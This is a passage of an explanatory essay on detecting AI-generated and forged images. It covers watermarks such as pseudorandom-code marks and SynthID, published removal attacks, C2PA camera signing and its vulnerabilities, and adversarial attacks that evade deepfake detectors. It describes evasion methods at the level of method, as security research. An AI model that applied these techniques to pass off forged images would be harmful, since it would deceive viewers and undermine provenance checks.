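
### Whether many tests are harder to fool

If Popescu and Farid were right that a growing set of tests becomes harder to fool, examiners could benefit from such mistakes. Böhme and Kirchner give a geometric reason to think they were right. A forger can fool a detector that measures one quantity by moving the picture past a single boundary, but if the detector measures several, the picture must fall within the normal range on all of them at once. They describe a steganography program that hid messages in JPEG files and then reduced one measure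 of blockiness to avoid detection. This worked against that measure, but analysts easily detected the program's use with another. Böhme and Kirchner still insist that researchers must measure how much harder additional tests make the forger's task.

The benefit depends on how much the tests overlap. Suppose an examiner has ten tests, each with an AUC of 0.95 and scores that follow a bell curve. At a false positive rate of 1%, a single test catches 50% of fakes. The examiner can run all ten and keep the overall false positive rate near 1% by setting each test's rate to 0.1%, but each then catches only 22% of fakes. If the tests make their errors independently, at least one of them will catch 92% of the fakes. But if all ten measure nearly the same thing, running them all is hardly better than running one. Pooling worked so well in the triangle test because the random noise is independent from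 one photograph to the next.

Tests that are independent on ordinary fakes may not be independent against a forger who knows them all. Such a forger can aim to pass every test at once and discard any result that fails one. The JPEG attacks of 2013 and 2014 show that this is possible for a small group of detectors, including some designed to catch earlier attacks. They are evidence against the conjecture in its strongest form. However, those detectors all checked for signs of JPEG compression or of attempts to hide it. A forger who also had to pass tests for sensor noise, colour interpolation and resizing would have to meet more constraints with the same picture.

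A learned detector, which combines many measurements into one score, can still be fooled by an attack that wasn't designed against it. In *Anti-forensics of JPEG Compression Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Luo, Zi and colleagues trained such a detector on 16,000 uncompressed images and compressed copies of them. On new images, it recognized at least 97% of ordinary JPEGs as compressed. It recognized fewer than 0.2% of the images treated with an older attack by Stamm's group, which hides both the gaps in the coefficients and the block edges.

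Luo and colleagues also built their own attack, in which one neural network edits the picture while a second learns to tell its edited pictures from uncompressed photographs. The networks train against each other, so the forger searches for and suppresses traces of the attack before any examiner sees the picture. The detector recognized between 0.4% and 16.5% of these images as compressed, depending on their size and quality.

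The detector was trained without attacked images, so it learned to recognize compression but not the signs that someone had hidden it. The tests by Li's and Valenzise's groups measure those signs directly. An examiner who added one of these tests to the learned detector would probably catch many forgeries that the detector misses, because the test can pick up the noise used to hide the compression.

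## The case that a secret key favours the examiner

Passive detectors are open to attack partly because forgers can study the same traces as examiners. Watermark designers expect to do better because they choose the signal themselves. The operator of an image generator draws a secret key at random, uses it to decide what to embed, and shares it only with whoever runs the verifier, so the forger doesn't know what to remove.

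The key also helps control false positives, as Zhang, Edelman and colleagues point out in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023). A photograph taken by someone who doesn't know the key can match it only by chance, and the examiner can limit how often that happens without knowing the distribution of genuine photographs.

### From the key to the threshold

*An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) describes a watermark placed in the random noise from which a generator starts. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and convert it into pixels at the end. In the paper's tests, the latent consisted of 16,384 numbers. The generator draws a random starting value for each number from a bell curve centred on zero, then removes noise step by step until the latent encodes a picture that fits the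 prompt. Each starting value is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the watermark is a hidden pattern in these signs.

The key is a list of parity checks. Each check lists three of the 16,384 positions and specifies whether the product of their signs should be positive or negative. At the settings Gunn and colleagues used for most of their tests, the key contains about 15,800 checks.

For each new picture, the generator draws a random sequence of signs that satisfies all the checks, then flips about 2% of them so that the pattern is harder to discover. It combines the resulting signs c with the sizes of ordinary random noise y:

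z_i = c_i · |y_i|

It then produces the picture from z as usual. The signs change from one picture to the next, and only the relationships within the secret triples stay the same.

To check a picture, the verifier runs the generation process backwards to estimate the starting noise. It doesn't need the prompt, but the estimate contains errors, and editing or compression adds more. The verifier then counts how many of the 15,800 checks the signs of the estimated noise satisfy. (The actual detector gives more weight to large values, because their signs are more reliable.) A picture made without the key has a 50% chance of satisfying each check, so it will usually satisfy 7,900 of them, give or take about 130. A threshold of 51% therefore keeps the false positive rate below 1%.

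If errors flip a share p of the signs, a check on t positions comes out right with a probability of roughly

½ + ½ · (1 − 2p)^t

With t = 3 and a fifth of the signs wrong, about 60% of the checks are still correct, far above the threshold. With a third of the signs wrong, the figure is just under 52%. The mark can survive this much damage because the verifier combines thousands of checks, each of which is only weak evidence. Gunn and colleagues also prove that the false positive rate stays within the limit the operator chooses for any image made independently of the key.

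### Marks on finished pixels

Google's SynthID adds its signal after the picture is complete. As Gowal, Bunel and colleagues explain in *SynthID-Image* (2025), one neural network, the encoder f, adds a faint pattern to a picture x, and another, the decoder g, looks for it. Google trains the two together to solve

min E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The right answer is +1 for a marked picture and −1 for an unmarked one. Before the decoder sees a picture, the training process applies a random everyday edit τ, such as a crop or a filter, so that the decoder learns to find the pattern afterwards. The constraint keeps the visible difference d between the original and the marked picture below a limit ε.

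Google then sets the decoder's threshold from its scores on a separate set of pictures, so the false positive rate is only an estimate, as it is for a passive detector.

The main advantage of this design is that one watermark works for all of Google's generators, including future ones. The decoder also avoids the slow process of running a generator backwards, which matters because Google expects to check pictures far more often than it marks them. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

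SynthID is very robust to ordinary processing. Gowal and colleagues tested a version intended for outside partners on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When the edits varied randomly in strength, it detected 99.98% of the watermarked photographs, compared with 90.6% for the best competing method. The detection rates were 98.1% and 56.0% in the hardest category, which combined edits at full strength.

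Gowal and colleagues' threat model covers deliberate query and white-box attacks. The forger may want to remove a mark, plant one in someone else's picture, or steal the networks or the secret keys. Someone who has the same picture with and without the mark has a considerable advantage. Google responded by making the pattern depend on the picture, so that a forger can't easily copy it from one image to another. It also trained the decoder against known attacks and kept the networks private. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible, and aim to make attacks require too many resources to run at scale for someone without the networks.

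They also note that Google can improve the decoder at any time but can't change the marks in pictures already published, so a weakness in the encoder's pattern remains in those pictures.

A user who downloads an open generator can skip a separate watermarking step. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) build the mark into the generator by retraining the part that converts latents into pixels. Their method identified the origin of a picture cropped to a tenth of its content with more than 90% accuracy, at a false positive rate below one in a million. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) train a watermark for latents, then build it into the generator, which makes marking up to 20 times faster than working on pixels.

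### What "undetectable" guarantees

Gunn and colleagues call their watermark undetectable in a precise sense. Suppose that someone without the key can request many pictures, choosing each prompt after seeing the earlier results, and then has to decide whether the generator adds watermarks. Let P₁ be the probability of deciding that it does when this is true, and P₀ the probability of deciding the same about an ordinary generator. Then for every efficient method of deciding,

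|P₁ − P₀| ≤ O(n^(−c)) for every c > 0

where n is the size of the latent. As the latent grows, every such method soon becomes hardly better than guessing. The reason lies in the signs, as *Reject and Report* (2026) explains. If they were truly random, the starting noise would be exactly the same as ordinary noise. They only appear random, but nobody without the key can feasibly tell the difference.

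Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced this kind of code in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). Its security depends on the assumption that it is hard to solve a large system of equations in zeros and ones when some of the given answers are wrong. This is a standard problem in cryptography called learning parity with noise.

A forger can't train a substitute detector if marked and unmarked pictures can't be told apart without the key. Gunn and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures for each of several watermarks, including their own. On new pictures, the networks did no better than chance on their own watermark but recognized all the others perfectly. One of the others, Gaussian Shading, uses the signs of the starting noise, like theirs, but repeats the same signs in every picture. In one set of examples, this put a rose in the same place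 every time.

The practical version does not meet all the conditions of the proof, and Gunn and colleagues warn against using their settings where undetectability is critical. One reason for caution is that a computer could try all of the roughly 730 billion ways to choose three positions out of 16,384. Given enough marked pictures, a forger could look for triples whose signs keep giving the same product, and so recover part of the key. With two positions per check there are only 134 million possibilities, and Gunn and colleagues report that fast attacks exist. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) has since presented attacks on this family of codes, estimated the computation they need at concrete settings, and tested them on real watermarking schemes.

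Longer checks would be harder to find, but wrong signs spoil them more easily. With seven positions, there are about 6 × 10²⁵ possible checks. But if a fifth of the signs are wrong, just over 51% of seven-position checks come out right, compared with 60% for triples.

Even perfect undetectability wouldn't prevent removal, because a forger can destroy a signal without finding it. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) states the code's tolerance as follows:

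d_H(c, ĉ) ≤ τ ⇒ Dec(k, ĉ) = m

Given the key k, the decoder recovers the message m as long as the estimated signs ĉ differ from the embedded signs c in at most τ places. To prevent this, the forger only has to change any τ + 1 signs.

In 2024, it seemed difficult to evade detection without ruining the picture. Gunn and colleagues tried ten kinds of attack and found that those that reduced detection below 99% also markedly degraded the pictures. Heavy JPEG compression, for example, reduced detection to 94% and visibly blurred the pictures. The strongest attack assumed that the forger had the generator's image encoder, which is public for Stable Diffusion but could be kept private by a company.

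### Limits on any watermark

Saberi and colleagues' *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023), which Zhang and colleagues summarize, sets out limits on both passive detectors and watermarks. Any passive detector must do worse as the distributions of generated and real pictures get closer, a limit that resembles Böhme and Kirchner's. If the watermarked pictures from a given key stay very close to ordinary ones, a forger can remove the mark by adding noise and then cleaning the picture with a diffusion model. If the mark changes the pictures more, a forger can train a substitute detector and search for small changes that fool it, but needs the real detector or many marked and unmarked pictures to do so.

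Pseudorandom codes seem to avoid both problems, at least in theory. For any one key, the permitted sign patterns are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, so the marked pictures aren't statistically close to ordinary pictures. But without the key, an attacker can't train a substitute detector to tell them apart.

Zhang and colleagues prove a more general result that also applies to these codes. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without significantly reducing quality, and they show that under certain assumptions no such watermark exists. The attacker needs only two tools, which the paper calls oracles, and can work without the key or knowledge of the method. The quality oracle gives a score Q(x, y) between 0 and 1 for how well picture y fulfils prompt x. The perturbation oracle makes a small random change to the picture, such as repainting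 a patch, and the result is at least as good as before with probability at least ε_pert.

The forger makes a change, keeps it if the quality is no lower than that of the original picture, and otherwise tries a different one. Repeating this produces a random walk through the set of good pictures. The theorem assumes that the walk can reach any good picture from any other and doesn't settle into a fixed cycle. After enough steps, the forger's position then hardly depends on where the walk began. Nor do the steps depend on the key, so the final picture is almost as unrelated to the key as a picture made by someone else. The verifier flags such a picture only at its false positive rate ε_pos. The forger therefore succeeds with a probability of about

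(1 − ε_pos) · (1 − ε_dist)

where ε_dist measures how much the position still depends on the start. An examiner can't block the attack by flagging more pictures, because that would mean accusing more innocent people. The main theorem guarantees only about half this success rate, since it assumes a well-connected walk only for pictures of at least median quality. The number of changes the forger must try grows in proportion to t_max/ε_pert, where t_max is the number of steps the walk needs to forget its starting point.

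The theorem gives no value of t_max for real pictures. Good pictures for one prompt might form separate groups, such as dogs facing left and dogs facing right, with only bad pictures in between. The walk might then never cross from one group to the other, or take far too long. But the forger only needs the walk to go far enough for the verifier's score to fall below the threshold, even if the result still depends on the starting picture. Zhang and colleagues mention another exception, prompts with only one good answer, but a generator can't embed a watermark there either.

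A more important limitation is that the theorem measures quality against the prompt, not the original picture, so the walk may end at a different picture that is equally good. That is enough for someone who wants any convincing image of a senator in hospital, but not for someone who wants to steal a particular illustration. If the forger must stay close to the original, the theorem doesn't rule out a secure watermark. The quality oracle may also be unreliable, since an automatic scorer can overlook flaws that people notice. Zhang and colleagues expect this problem to shrink, because better models should also be better judges.

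Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on two image watermarks, using an image model to repaint small squares and a model of human preferences to judge the results. After 100 accepted changes, the average p-value, roughly the chance that an unmarked picture would score as high, rose from below 0.0001 to 0.06 for Stable Signature and 0.21 for an older watermark. GPT-4 slightly preferred the original images to the repainted ones. They call these findings preliminary because the repainting model was only somewhat weaker than the generators whose images it altered.

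### Measured removal rates

More efficient attacks followed. UnMarker (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) alters the structure of a picture's frequencies without using a generative model. *MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a public diffusion model to estimate the noise a picture started from. A generated picture's final latent still correlates with that noise, so the attack adjusts the latent until the correlation disappears, while changing the visible picture as little as possible.

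In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) overwrite a watermark by adding a second one. A watermark encoder searches for a small change that controls a detector's output, and removing a watermark requires the same kind of change. They found that the best way to overwrite a watermark added to finished pixels was usually to apply the same method again with a different message. For watermarks made during generation, the best method was ZoDiac.

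In *ProxyEraseAgent*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that the forger has a single marked picture and no information about its watermark. Their system runs the picture through public watermark decoders and finds those that respond most confidently. It uses these as stand-ins for the real decoder while searching for a combination of warping, compression, regeneration and small pixel changes that disrupts their outputs.

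None of these attacks needs the victim's key or access to the victim's verifier. In the table, "bits correct" is the share of the hidden message that the verifier still decodes correctly. Guessing would give 50%. The quality scores for UnMarker and MarkNull use the same composite measure, where higher is better.

| Attack | What the forger needs | Watermarks tested | Result | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
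| Random walk (Zhang and colleagues) | An unmarked image model and a quality scorer | Stable Signature and an older watermark | Average p-values of 0.06 and 0.21 | Slightly worse, according to GPT-4 |
| UnMarker (Cao and colleagues' test) | The picture | Eight, with 100 pictures each | 92% of bits correct | 3.0 |
| MarkNull | The picture and a public diffusion model | The same eight | 53% of bits correct | 3.9 |
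| UnMarker (Cao and colleagues' test) | The picture | SynthID, 20 pictures | No mark found in any | 2.9 |
| MarkNull | The picture and a public diffusion model | SynthID, 20 pictures | No mark found in any | 3.9 |
| Re-watermarking (Bulychev and colleagues) | A watermarking tool that suits the victim's method | Eight, on two image collections | Detection near zero for five, above 50% for two | Often less than half the damage of the strongest regeneration attacks |
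| ProxyEraseAgent (Yao and colleagues) | The picture and public decoders | Eleven, with 100 photographs each | At least 10% of bits wrong in 94.8% of cases | Within a fixed limit on visible change |

The SynthID results are serious but rest on little data. Even if an attack succeeds on all 20 pictures, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. Cao and colleagues also checked for the mark by asking Gemini, the chatbot that gave The Intercept opposite answers about the same image. Still, the test is more credible because the only attack that failed was of a kind that Gowal and colleagues had specifically hardened SynthID against. That attack, regeneration with a variational autoencoder (a fairly weak image model), failed on all 20 pictures. Regeneration with an ordinary diffusion model, a technique from 2023, succeeded every time, so the forger didn't need the newest methods.

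For the other watermarks, MarkNull's average of 53% makes the removal of the messages look more complete than it is. The average combines 65% for one watermark with 42% for another, and the typical distance from 50%, the result expected from guessing, is about seven points. A result well below 50% means that the message is still there in inverted form, as Cao and colleagues point out about rival attacks on video. A result of 65% is also far from guessing. If a mark carries 100 bits, an unmarked picture would match 65 or more of them less than once in 500 tries.

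For the pseudorandom code, MarkNull left 51% of the bits correct, which suggests that the robustness Gunn and colleagues found in 2024 did not last. But they had also found that their detector can recognize the mark even when it can no longer read the message, and bit accuracy doesn't measure this. The test also favoured the forger, because the pictures came from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the attack used version 1.5, a close relative. If a company keeps its generator private, a forger may not have access to such a relative.

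ProxyEraseAgent's 94.8% success rate depends on a lenient definition of success. An error rate of 10% may be enough to make a message unreadable, since some watermarks can correct only 8 to 10% of wrong bits. But an examiner who knows which message to expect could still detect the mark easily, because an unmarked picture would match 90 of 100 bits less than once in 10¹⁶ tries. The public watermarks were also weaker than SynthID. BM3D, the noise-reduction program that Tailanián and colleagues used for comparison, met the same definition of success in 61.6% of cases.

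Removal rates also vary with how strongly the forger processes the picture and with what the researchers count as removal. *Vanishing Watermarks* (Guo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that diffusion regeneration left almost no recoverable messages from VINE, a watermark designed to resist such editing. In Cao and colleagues' test, however, a diffusion regeneration attack left 92% of VINE's bits correct.

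Re-watermarking replaces one message with another, which is useful to someone who wants to claim a picture as their own or hide which service produced it. However, if the same type of watermark is applied again, a verifier that only checks for the presence of such a mark may still find one. The attack also requires the encoder, which is freely available for the methods in the study but not for SynthID.

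The forger benefits from knowing which method the operator used, even without the key. Bulychev and colleagues draw this conclusion from "Erasing the Invisible", a watermark-removal competition at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, where attacks that used this knowledge were better at removing watermarks than attacks that did not. With many watermarks, the forger can work out the method from the marked pictures. Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier that identified the method from a single picture with 88 to 95% accuracy. The eight watermarks in their study did not include a pseudorandom code.

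## The case for signing genuine content instead

Detectors and watermarks fail when a forger removes the signals they depend on. Some researchers and camera makers therefore propose marking genuine pictures instead of detecting fakes. A camera signs each photograph with a cryptographic key, and editing programs sign a record of what they change. Even someone who fully understands the method cannot produce a valid signature without a key.

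Supporters want signing mainly to protect real photographs from false claims that they are fake. Sam Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that the human rights group WITNESS began building tools for trustworthy photography about fifteen years ago, after people dismissed real footage from places like Syria as fake. A signature could have helped McConnell's office in the same way by showing that a camera took its photograph and when, though it could not have shown that the room was in a rehabilitation facility.

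### From Friedman's camera to C2PA

The idea of signing genuine content is older than most passive detectors. Gary Friedman proposed it at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in *The trustworthy digital camera* (1993). An examiner could compare a suspicious film print with its negative, but a digital camera leaves no physical original.

Friedman's camera computes a hash H(I) of the image file I. This is a short string of bits that comes out very different if even one bit of the file changes. The camera then encrypts the hash with a private key, which produces the signature s. Anyone who receives a file I′ can decrypt the signature with the matching public key and compare the result with the file's own hash:

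s = Encrypt(H(I), private key)

I′ is unaltered if Decrypt(s, public key) = H(I′)

Working out the private key from the public one would take far too long, so the manufacturer can publish the public key. Anyone can then check a picture without a secret key, whereas checking a watermark usually requires one. In the patent application *Digital Camera with Apparatus for Authentication of Images*, Friedman stored the private key in a chip that nobody could read after it left the factory. Each camera had its own key, so one stolen key would not discredit the others.

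Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues addressed the problem of time and place in *An Authenticated Camera* (1996). Their camera had to contact a base station before and after taking a series of pictures.

These designs certify a picture as it leaves the camera, but newspapers crop and brighten photographs before they print them. The C2PA standard therefore records edits as well. Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a camera or program writes a list of assertions about the picture, such as which device took it. One assertion contains a hash of the file's content. The camera or program then puts the hashes of all the assertions into a "claim" and signs the claim. If someone changes the picture, its hash no longer matches the assertion, and if they change the assertion to fit, it no longer matches the signed claim. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest.

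Suppose a picture editor crops a signed photograph. The cropped image no longer matches the original hash, so the editing program adds a new manifest with a new hash and a record of the crop. The earlier manifest stays in the file. If the editor wants to remove something from it, such as the photographer's name, the program deletes that assertion and records the deletion in the new manifest.

A viewer's software starts with the newest manifest. It then follows C2PA's order, checking the signature, the timestamp, whether the issuer has revoked the signer's certificate, the assertions, any earlier material the picture came from, and finally the picture itself. It must also decide whether to trust the signer, since anyone can generate a key. A white paper from C2PA (2025) describes lists of trusted signers and trusted timestamp services for this purpose. Passing every check shows that a listed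 signer vouched for the record and that nobody has tampered with the protected parts. C2PA says its credentials don't establish whether the record is true.

### What the forger does instead

Removing a signature is trivial. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that any recompression breaks the hash, even if the picture looks the same. But a forger rarely gains much this way. Obtaining a false signature is more useful, as is passing off an unsigned fake as one of the many genuine photographs that also have no signature.

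How well these strategies work depends on two numbers. Let a be the share of genuine photographs that reach the examiner with a valid camera signature, and f the share of fakes that do. By Bayes' rule, a valid signature multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by

a / f

and a missing one multiplies the odds that it is fake by

(1 − f) / (1 − a)

If 1% of genuine photographs and 0.001% of fakes carry valid signatures, a valid signature raises the odds that a photograph is genuine a thousandfold. A missing signature raises the odds that it is fake by only 1%. For a missing signature to raise those odds tenfold, about 90% of genuine photographs would have to arrive with their signatures intact. Signing can therefore protect individual photographers long before it helps anyone expose fakes. This protection depends on false signatures staying rare. A forger who finds a way to get one can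 usually repeat it, and a signed fake is more convincing than an unsigned one.

A forger can also target the viewer. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a report from Microsoft, points out that someone can paste the Content Credentials logo onto a picture. Friedman foresaw a similar trick, a counterfeit checking program that approves every picture, and suggested testing any checking program on a picture known to be altered.

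### A camera that signed an AI image

Nikon introduced C2PA signing on its Z6III camera on August 27, 2025. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could sign pictures it had not taken. The photographer Adam Horshack had discovered that its multiple-exposure mode would accept an image from another camera, combine it with a new exposure and sign the result. Horshack first used a photograph of a screenshot. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the camera then signed an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

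The camera signed the pixels with its own key without checking where they came from, so Horshack did not have to break the cryptography or extract the key.

Nikon suspended the service and announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. That was the right response, but it didn't immediately stop the forgeries. A camera with a certificate could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service. The common verification tools also didn't check for revocation by default, though they rejected the forged pictures when Horshack forced them to check. In August 2026, almost a year after the suspension, the service was still disabled, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

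Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that Adobe's checking tool still accepted a forged Nikon picture months after Nikon had revoked the certificate. A second tool rejected the picture, but neither tool reported the revocation. C2PA makes checking for revocation optional to protect privacy, because asking an issuer about a certificate can reveal which pictures someone is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that software could instead download a list of all revoked certificates, which would protect privacy better, but C2PA forbids this.

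They found several other faults in the standard and the products built on it:

- A timestamp service signs the time separately, and nothing in the signed record refers to that timestamp. A forger can replace it without invalidating the signature.
- Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores a photograph's location in a part of the file that the hash doesn't cover, an arrangement that C2PA allows so that people can remove private details later. The researchers inserted a false location, and a checking tool displayed it without a warning.
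- A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Expired certificates are one cause of such failures. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

Krawetz is a long-standing critic of C2PA, but the team demonstrated these faults on real files, so readers don't have to rely on the team's judgement. Most of the faults look repairable. Proposed remedies include compulsory revocation checks, timestamps inside the signed record, extra signatures for deletions and independent audits of certified products. Google and C2PA adopted some of the suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro and in version 2.3 of the standard, but version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

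Securing the device that holds the key may be harder. David Buchanan's *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (August 2026) showed that Google's Pixel camera app, which has the highest security rating C2PA defines, could also be made to sign an AI-generated image.

### Signing at the sensor

Apple (2026) argues that earlier systems sign photographs too late. A phone processes a photograph heavily, and if it signs only afterwards, an attacker who controls the operating system can change the picture first. On the iPhone 18 Pro, an optional mode called Reference Image makes the main camera's sensor sign the raw pixels before they reach the rest of the phone. Apple's servers later check that signature, turn the pixels into a viewable picture and sign the result.

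The phone also collects signed timestamps from Apple, on average every 15 minutes, and requests another after each photograph. The picture must have been taken between that timestamp and the one before it. This resembles the base station that Schneier and colleagues proposed thirty years earlier. Every finished picture carries the same Apple signature, so outsiders can't tell whether two came from the same phone, but Apple can still revoke fraudulent pictures.

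This design blocks Horshack's method, in which pixels from elsewhere enter the camera before it signs. It doesn't stop someone from displaying a fake on a screen and photographing it. The sensor captured those pixels, so the signature is valid and everything it certifies is correct. Developers raised this objection soon after Apple published the Reference Image design, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

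Friedman had anticipated the problem in 1993. The camera in the patent application adds a border to each picture with details including the aperture and focus distance. A supposed street scene in focus at 40 centimetres would look suspicious. The clue is weaker if the forger photographs a large screen from further away.

Sony now sells a more direct check, the *Camera Authenticity Solution*, which can verify that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject and not a flat screen, although it works only for still pictures. It is unlikely to help with flat subjects such as documents. Apple runs a private AI model that checks whether the raw data appear to come from one of its sensors, but Gregory notes that Apple doesn't specify in its technical paper whether the model detects photographed screens.

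Any such test is a passive detector, so the forger can try to hide the traces it relies on. But the camera maker has an advantage over a newsroom, because it can measure depth or inspect raw sensor data that the published file no longer contains.

### Cost, politics and adoption

In 2012, Böhme and Kirchner thought the only alternative to making passive forensics secure was a closed system of trustworthy cameras, which they called "certainly costly and most likely politically unviable".

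Cost has been less of an obstacle than Böhme and Kirchner expected, at least for cameras. Google and Apple include signing in mass-market phones. Leica builds a dedicated chip into cameras, and in December 2026 Sony opened its service to individual photographers for a licence fee, as Stout reported in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. But these schemes are voluntary and partly incompatible. Böhme and Kirchner had in mind a closed system in which an unsigned photograph would be suspicious, and nobody has come close to building one.

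The political doubt is harder to dismiss, because a rule that every trustworthy picture must identify its source would endanger some of the people whose pictures matter most. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy Identity and Trust in C2PA* reports that C2PA's users disagree over whether creators' identities should always stay attached to their work. The standard asks companies to let people opt in, but the Forum warns that products could override this. Apple's feature avoids identifying photographers, but it launched with restrictions in China and the EU, according to iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026).

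Signing photographs also works only if websites preserve the manifest. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, notes that Facebook's messaging service strips it from pictures. Keeping it would add tens or hundreds of kilobytes to every file, which would be expensive for a social network, and Goedecke thinks regulation would probably be needed to make platforms do it.

The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, checks how many pictures on news sites have a C2PA manifest. By July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* had counted 15 among 6,845 images, or 0.22%, up from 0.09% in May. The count doesn't distinguish pictures that lost their manifests from those that never had one. If 0.22% of genuine photographs had manifests, a missing manifest would raise the odds that a picture is fake by about 0.2%.

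Thirteen of the 15 records were valid. One certificate had expired, and one picture had changed after signing, which typically happens when a website recompresses its images. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, the IPTC itself four, Adobe three and Canva two. None of the signatures came from a camera maker, although an Adobe manifest can have a camera's record beneath it.

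## What the forger can learn about the detector

Very few photographs reach an examiner with a signature, so newsrooms and platforms will go on using detectors and watermark checks. Many published attacks defeat these tools almost completely, but they often used a copy of the detector, which a real forger may not have. If the attacks depend on that access, their success rates are a poor guide to what real forgers can do, and a company can protect its detector by keeping it private.

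### Following the gradient

Most current detectors are neural networks that compute a score f(x) from the pixels of an image x. The higher the score, the more likely the image is fake. A forger who has the network looks for a change δ that makes the score as low as possible:

min f(x + δ), subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

Here i indexes the colour values in the picture, and ε limits how much each may change. Colour values range from 0 to 255, so an ε of 8/255 lets each one rise or fall by up to 8 levels.

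The forger starts by computing the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each colour value rose slightly. The software that trains neural networks can calculate this for every value at once. The forger then moves each value a small step in the direction that lowers the score, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats the process; ten rounds are often enough.

Such small changes work because there are so many of them. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and the forger's changes to them all push the detector's score the same way. Random changes would mostly cancel out. If every value mattered equally, the coordinated changes would have almost 400 times the typical effect of random ones of the same size.

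Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, attacked a leading detector of the time. It had been trained on pictures from one generator but also recognized those from ten others, with an AUC of about 0.95. When Carlini and Farid changed the lowest bit of every pixel, which moves a colour value by one level, the AUC fell to 0.0005. With the threshold set at 5% false positives, half of the fakes passed when they changed the lowest bit of only 1% of the pixels, and about 90% passed when they changed 4%. Getting real photographs flagged as fake was harder. They had to change just under 7% of the pixels to do this for half of the photographs.

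They also made a visible patch, covering 1% of the picture, that worked on any fake and reduced the detector's AUC to 0.085. In another attack, they changed one of the generator's inputs instead of the finished pictures, which reduced the AUC from 0.99 to 0.17.

For the transfer attack, Carlini and Farid worked as if they had no access to the detector. They trained a simpler one on their own collection of real and generated pictures, and it reached an AUC of only 0.85. Pictures altered to fool this substitute also fooled the original detector, whose AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.22. At that level, the detector usually rates a fake as more genuine than a real photograph.

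The detector may have been unusually fragile. The changes needed to fool it were about ten times smaller than those needed to fool a network that recognizes ordinary objects. The average change also followed the 8-by-8 grid of JPEG compression. Carlini and Farid suspected, but did not confirm, that the detector had learned an accidental difference in how its training pictures were compressed.

Since 2020, diffusion models have largely replaced the generators in that study, and many newer detectors build on CLIP, which learned from a far wider range of pictures. Forgers have gained too, because they can now download several good detectors to use as substitutes.

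### When a substitute is good enough

In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on pictures from four diffusion models. With access to the detector they were attacking, they reduced the AUC of all seven to 0.05 or less while changing each pixel value by at most 16/255 of the full range.

With a single substitute, the result depended on whether the substitute and the target had similar architectures. An attack on any of the three CLIP-based detectors reduced the AUC of the other two to 0.20 or less. The same pictures barely affected two detectors built on convolutional networks, an older design that picks up local patterns. Their AUC stayed at 0.93 or above. Attacks on either of those two transferred almost perfectly to the other but had little effect on two of the CLIP-based detectors.

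A forger who doesn't know the target's architecture can attack several substitute detectors at once by minimizing their average score. Eddoubi and colleagues did this with six of seven detectors and tested the resulting pictures on the seventh. Its AUC fell to between 0.02 and 0.36, depending on which detector was left out. Random noise within the same limits did little damage, so image degradation alone doesn't explain the drop.

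The detector left out was usually closely related to one of the six, which made the forger's task easier. Eddoubi and colleagues also tested five detectors that other teams had trained independently. The AUCs of two fell from 0.78 to 0.15 and from 0.93 to 0.34, while the other three lost only 20 to 25% of their AUC.

Another weakness of these figures is that Eddoubi and colleagues altered the real photographs to look fake, as well as altering the fakes, whereas Carlini and Farid altered only the fakes. A forger rarely controls the real photographs in an examiner's queue. Suppose a detector's scores for real and fake images follow two bell curves with an AUC of 0.90, and an attack on the fakes alone would reduce it to 0.50. Also shifting the real photographs' scores by the same amount in the opposite direction would reduce the AUC to 0.10.

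In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) altered both real and fake pictures too, but they also report accuracy at a fixed threshold. Under their strongest attack, which used several substitute detectors, four detectors classified an average of 1.1% of pictures correctly. Half of the pictures were fakes, so the detectors caught at most 2.2% of the fakes on average. The forger's success against these detectors therefore doesn't depend on altering the real photographs.

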